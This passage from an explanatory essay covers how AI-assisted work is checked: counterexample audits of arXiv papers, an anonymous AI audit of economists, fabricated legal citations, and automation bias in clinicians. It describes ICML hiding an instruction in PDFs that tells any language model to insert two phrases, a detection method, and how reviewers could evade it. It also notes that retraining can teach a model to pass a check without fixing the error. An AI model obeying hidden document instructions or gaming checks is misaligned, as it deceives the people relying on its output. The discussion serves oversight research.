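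Lawyers have kept such records since the nineteenth century. Before relying on a past judgment, an American lawyer looks it up in a citator, a reference service that lists later cases that cite the judgment and flags any that overruled it. Lean does something similar automatically. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), if somebody changes one part of a formal proof, the compiler identifies exactly which later results need attention. This works only for results written in Lean, and the three withdrawn manuscripts were in ordinary prose.

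### Counterexamples in arXiv papers

Most mathematics papers have no Lean code, but a model can still test their theorems by looking for a counterexample, a single case in which a theorem fails. For example, the number 2 disproves the claim that every prime number is odd, and anyone can confirm this.

In October 2026, researchers at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, used this method on papers from arXiv. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for counterexamples, each of which was then checked and graded for severity. A finding was graded "edge" if the author's intention was clear but the literal wording failed in some case, "minor" if the error had a simple fix, and "major" if a central claim needed reworking.

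| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The fall in major errors, from about 6% to 1.5%, is based on 39 of the earlier papers but only two of the 137 later ones. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, two or fewer major errors would have turned up only about 1% of the time, so the drop is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because two cases in 137 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample is stronger evidence that something changed.

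Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Colleagues had told him they did this, and over a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged some use of AI. He also suggests that, because some of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that a model wrote. Both explanations could be true, and the figures for minor errors don't distinguish between them, since either effect would lower those figures too.

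Even if Gehrunger's preferred explanation is right, the drop may exaggerate how much the papers improved. Suppose 10% of the earlier papers had a major error, and the model could find it in 6% of papers but not in the other 4%. If authors then used a similar model to fix most of the errors it could find, a later study with the original model might report a rate of 1.5%. The 4% it could not detect would remain, so the true rate would be 5.5%. The reported rate would have fallen by three quarters, but the true rate by less than half.

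Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by having experts, or a proof checker, examine a random sample from both periods. If the errors in AI-written papers are merely harder for models to detect, a different kind of checker should find more of them. An experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda with papers on economic theory, mentioned in Cowen's extract from *The Economist*, gives some reason to keep people involved. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one.

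Gehrunger recommends that mathematicians run their older papers through a model too. This would extend correction to work accepted long ago, at a lower cost than any journal could have managed with human referees. It would also send many more reports to authors, some of whom have retired or died. arXiv has no editor to rule on disputed theorems.

### An audit that others could not rerun

A dispute among economists in autumn 2026 showed what can happen when a challenge bypasses every such procedure. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are known for research on inequality and taxing the rich. An anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published an AI audit of 138 papers by one or both of them, many with co-authors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, recomputing its main numbers where they could. A third agent tried to refute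 each reported problem, dropped those it refuted, and graded the rest.

The audit lists 2,035 problems and rates 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number. By its count, 69% of the papers have at least one of these, and 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction made the paper's claim look stronger than it was. The audit became widely known through a blog post with the same title, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026), in which the economist Tyler Cowen called for "a radical revaluation" of the work.

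Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job. He replied that researchers around the world had scrutinised the work for years, that the code and data were public, and that science advances through comments and refinements in journals and at conferences. Kelkar (2026), a Berkeley colleague of both economists, recounts the dispute in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* and points out that the auditor shared neither data nor code, so nobody could check the audit. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomes AI replication in general because it has made independent checks so cheap. But he holds that "replications must also be replicable", and considers the auditor's failure to meet that standard reason enough to ignore the exercise.

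Pielke's rule seems right for the totals. Without the prompts and the agents' working, nobody can tell how many of the 2,035 problems are real, or how many times the auditor ran the process before publishing. The 97% is especially hard to interpret. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined each paper's main claim, which may have steered the agents towards errors that exaggerated it. The auditor also didn't publish the same audit of other economists for comparison. The audit found about 15 problems per paper, while Refine flagged about 42 per paper in a random sample from leading journals. Refine found grave errors in only 10% of its papers and the audit found them in 69%, but the two may have used very different thresholds for a grave error.

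But ignoring the whole audit would go too far, because readers can check some of its objections without the auditor's help. One objection concerns a 2026 paper on a minimum tax for very wealthy British households. The tax would charge the difference between 2% of a household's wealth and the income tax it already pays. The auditor alleges that the paper assumes everyone worth over £100 million pays 0.2% of their wealth, although the study it cites uses 1.2% for those worth up to £1 billion. The auditor calculates that the tax would raise about £8 billion with that study's figures, instead of £10 billion. An economist can check this allegation against both papers. If it is right, the auditor's anonymity doesn't matter, and the authors should correct the estimate or explain their choice.

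Zucman's defence also has strong and weak points. Publishing code and data is a strong one, because it let the auditor look for errors and lets others test the accusations. Long scrutiny is a weaker one, because referees seldom rerun an analysis, and evidence from economics journals suggests that accepted papers often contain problems nobody noticed.

Kelkar argues that AI replication could help researchers who cooperate, but that adversaries will use it to produce an endless stream of papers and counter-papers. That could happen if challenges keep going straight to social media, where nobody has to answer them and nobody can settle them. A journal could instead accept AI-generated objections on condition that the challenger shares the code and lists the most serious error first. It could then ask the authors to reply to that objection, and read the rest only if it holds up. This would let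 a challenger with one good point get a ruling without anyone having to spend much time on a challenger with 2,000 weak ones.

### Correcting a model's work

Of the four conditions of transfer, open evidence matters most here, and developers can often meet it more fully for an AI's work than people do for their own. A researcher may forget why they dropped ten observations, but an agent's system can log every command. The logs help only if somebody publishes them. Rerunning the work also requires the same version of the model, which its developer may have retired, so it is safer to keep code, data and proofs that work without the model.

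Whether the checker's errors differ from the generator's depends on the kind of rerun. They differ substantially when the checker is Lean, as in KAPPA's checks of statistics papers. Running an agent's code a second time mostly repeats the same errors, because the same bug gives the same answer. The MathArena figures don't show how well a model does with papers that another model helped to write.

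Challengers often have something to gain, such as publicity or a political victory. This is less of a problem than it would be for a judge, because a hostile critic, like the opposing side in a trial, has a good reason to look for errors. It becomes a problem when the critic also decides whether the objection is right. The anonymous auditor's third agent made that decision, and OpenAI makes it for its own manuscripts.

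The last condition, that a negative finding must have consequences, is the weakest. Someone who finds a mistake in a chatbot's answer can usually report it to the company, but other people who received the same mistake will probably never hear about it. Journals correct one paper at a time, which is a poor pattern for AI errors because one model may have given thousands of people the same wrong dose or misquoted judgment. Aviation offers a better pattern. A developer who confirms a serious error could search for it in other outputs, warn the users who received it, and add the case to the tests that the next version must pass.

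## The people who sign for the result

A developer who finds a serious error can warn everyone who received it only if someone is responsible for doing so. The professions assign this responsibility in advance by having a named person sign for the work. If the work is wrong, that person can lose money, their reputation or the right to practise.

### What a signature commits a person to

In an American federal court, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks this promise, and usually the law firm too. State licensing authorities can suspend or disbar the lawyer. An engineer who seals drawings takes responsibility for the design, even if junior colleagues drew it. A doctor who signs a prescription may face a negligence claim from the patient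 and an investigation by a licensing body, no matter who or what suggested the drug.

A signature gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't ensure that they do. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A late change to the supporting rods had doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings without calculating the effect. Two engineers were held responsible and lost their Missouri licences.

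### Fabricated citations in court

The best-known case of a lawyer signing for a model's mistakes is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin, a legal researcher, summarises it in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them less for citing fake cases than for failing in their duty to check their filings and then refusing to admit the mistake.

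The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the number of cases per quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, which puts it on pace for about 200. Some recent cases may not have reached the database yet, so the real decline is probably smaller. Charlotin mostly credits better models for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

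The database includes only fakes that a court noticed. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park looked for the rest in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports that about 6% of citations were defective over the whole period, with no spike after chatbots arrived. People already made so many citation errors that the invented cases did not stand out. The two kinds of error can do different damage, since a reader can often find a real case despite a wrong page number but will never find an invented one. Still, the researchers seem right to conclude that courts should not treat an error differently because a machine made it, since the lawyer promised to check the citation whatever its origin.

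### Do sanctions change how lawyers check?

Courts now impose much heavier penalties than in *Mata*, though not consistently. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, but about three quarters of that came from one lawyer's misconduct in Oregon. Some judges also restrict the lawyer's work. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising there for six months. They had not checked citations supplied by their brief writers, and then repeatedly denied that AI was involved. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case.

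Courts can also penalize the employer, who decides how much time and training lawyers get. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Cook County case in which the lawyer had to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a judge in Maine instead ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and set up "clear procedures" at her firm. That order may do more to prevent future mistakes than a modest fine would.

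It is hard to tell whether any of this deters people. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, May 2026) reported that filings with fabricated citations were still increasing every year, despite predictions that sanctions would stop them. The later fall could be due to sanctions, better models or both. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check citations. Charlotin's data might help to separate the explanations, because it also includes cases brought or defended by people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. If fear of professional discipline explains the decline, lawyers' cases should fall faster than theirs.

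Some lawyers correct only what the other side has caught. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the claimants' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. The new brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

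### Do newer models still invent references?

The leading models now rarely invent references in ordinary use, but they still can when they have to answer from memory. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricated citations.

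Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the references.

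The two results are compatible. A model writing a review can choose papers it knows well, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular sentence. Their newest model was also from May 2026, while Queen and Zou's was from September. But a model can become more dangerous in one setting as it improves in others. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that newer open models cite far more sources than their predecessors, and so give more fake ones per answer when they have no internet access. It tentatively suggests that training with search tools taught the models to cite routinely, and that they continue to do so without the tools.

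Even a model that never invented a case could misrepresent a real one. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which a GPT-5 agent used legal databases to look for errors planted in briefs. It caught every non-existent case, but only 84.0% of the passages that misrepresented a real case. A lawyer could therefore leave the search for invented cases largely to software and use the time saved to read the real ones.

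Scientists also sign for their references, but they have less to fear if those references are wrong. About one biomedical paper in 277 published in early 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Two former editors of medical journals want such papers retracted, because authors take responsibility for the whole paper and retractions might make them check. Others, including Topaz, would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the fake reference. Topaz's rule better fits the purpose of a retraction, which is to warn readers that the findings are unreliable. Journals could still penalise careless authors in other ways.

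### How ICML caught reviewers using AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to punish carelessness directly. For its 2026 conference, it assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI was assigned to the ban. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that the conference might reject papers submitted by reviewers who broke the rules.

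Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how the ban was enforced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking a given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both almost certainly came from a model. A person also checked every flagged review. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review written under the ban at one in 10,000.

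ICML found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for the right to submit papers, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions linked to them. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. Some co-authors who had broken no rule presumably had their papers rejected too.

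Baumann and colleagues argue that a ban on AI in reviewing is impossible to enforce. ICML's method partly supports them, because reviewers could evade it by removing the hidden instruction or rewriting the model's text, and the method was public for most of the review period. The 1% are therefore mainly people who pasted in a PDF and copied out the answer. But a rule can be worth having even if it catches only the most careless offenders. The larger limitation is that the hidden phrases showed who had used AI but not whether their reviews were wrong, and Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews they deleted.

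### What can replace sanctions for a model

A model has no professional licence or career to lose, so the closest substitute for professional sanctions is to make the organisation that uses it pay for its mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was negligent.

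Liability works best when a mistake does obvious harm to someone who can afford to sue. It works poorly when a model gives thousands of people slightly bad advice, because few of them will connect their loss to the advice.

A developer can also retrain a model or withdraw it, and customers can switch to another. Withdrawing a faulty model stops every copy at once, which disciplining one lawyer cannot do for a whole profession. But retraining against a particular check can teach a model to pass that check without fixing the underlying problem, as happens with grading rubrics. A retrained model may also make new mistakes, so the developer has to test it for more than the error that prompted the change.

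Both remedies depend on records. A useful log would record which version of the model produced an output, what material the model was given, who approved the result, what that person changed and how long the approval took. A manager who sees that an employee approved 40 medical summaries in ten minutes has little reason to trust the signatures on them.

The record may also show that the signatory never had a fair chance to check the work. In a recent Delaware case, a federal judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system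 fails, despite having little control over it. A company that has one employee approve 500 AI decisions a day puts that employee in this position without making its customers safer.

### Do human signatories catch the errors?

Having a person sign off on a model's work protects users only if that person notices mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes people less likely to notice them. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. They gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

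Doctors who saw only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the faulty advice affected only the three cases that contained it, it lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore its advice. The trial was small, and a real system would not be wrong half the time. Fewer errors would do less total damage, but they might also make doctors more trusting and so less likely to catch each one.

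Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 46% among the most experienced.

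Yet AI can improve screening as a whole. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in 2026, showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

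These findings are compatible because, if the AI is right often enough, its help can outweigh the harm from people following its mistakes. MASAI therefore supports using that combination of software and radiologists, but it doesn't show that the radiologists caught the software's errors. A hospital that replaced the software with a worse product could not count on the radiologists to catch the additional errors.

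The threat of liability may make automation bias worse. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with the AI even when it seems wrong.

### Ways to keep people alert

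The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's, like nurses doing an independent double check. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, which helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

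Users may also dislike the extra effort. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think before accepting the advice, for example by asking them to make their own decision first. Those designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction may therefore choose the version whose users catch the fewest errors.

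Planting known errors can show whether the person signing is still paying attention. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors among a month's AI summaries and a reviewer catches 35. The estimated catch rate is 70%, and the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%. At that estimated rate, if the reviewer also handles 10,000 real summaries and 1% are wrong, about 30 wrong ones will get through. The hospital has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient's record, and the planted errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes.

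More planted errors might also make people better at finding real ones. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added mammograms with known results to normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This supports the worry that human checking will get worse as models' errors become rarer. But to raise the error rate from 1% to 10%, the hospital would have to add ten summaries with planted errors to every 100 real ones, which would take up a lot of the reviewers' time.

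Reviewers need that time. In a 2015 pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. The study is tiny, but it suggests that an employer who doubles a reviewer's quota should measure the catch rate again. One way to reduce the load is to use software to choose which scans get a second reader, as MASAI did. That is safe only if the software rarely gives a dangerous case a low score, so somebody should check a random sample of the low-scoring scans.

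Human signatories meet the first condition of transfer, making different errors from the model, only when they judge independently. A doctor who follows a model's faulty advice repeats its error. The second condition holds better than with most other methods because signatories who pass bad work have something to lose, though a tight quota can push them to pass it anyway. The condition of open evidence is met only if signatories can see the sources and have time to read them. A negative finding has consequences only if they have the authority to stop the work and an employer who will not punish the delay.

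### What the EU requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A lawyer's drafting tool generally falls outside this category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or override it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

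The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing delays until 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Providers should check the amended text of the Act before relying on these dates.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The doctors in Qazi's trial had trained in using AI and could override it, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. A provider could give better evidence of effective oversight by planting errors in realistic work, having overseers check it at the pace customers will expect, and reporting how many errors they found.
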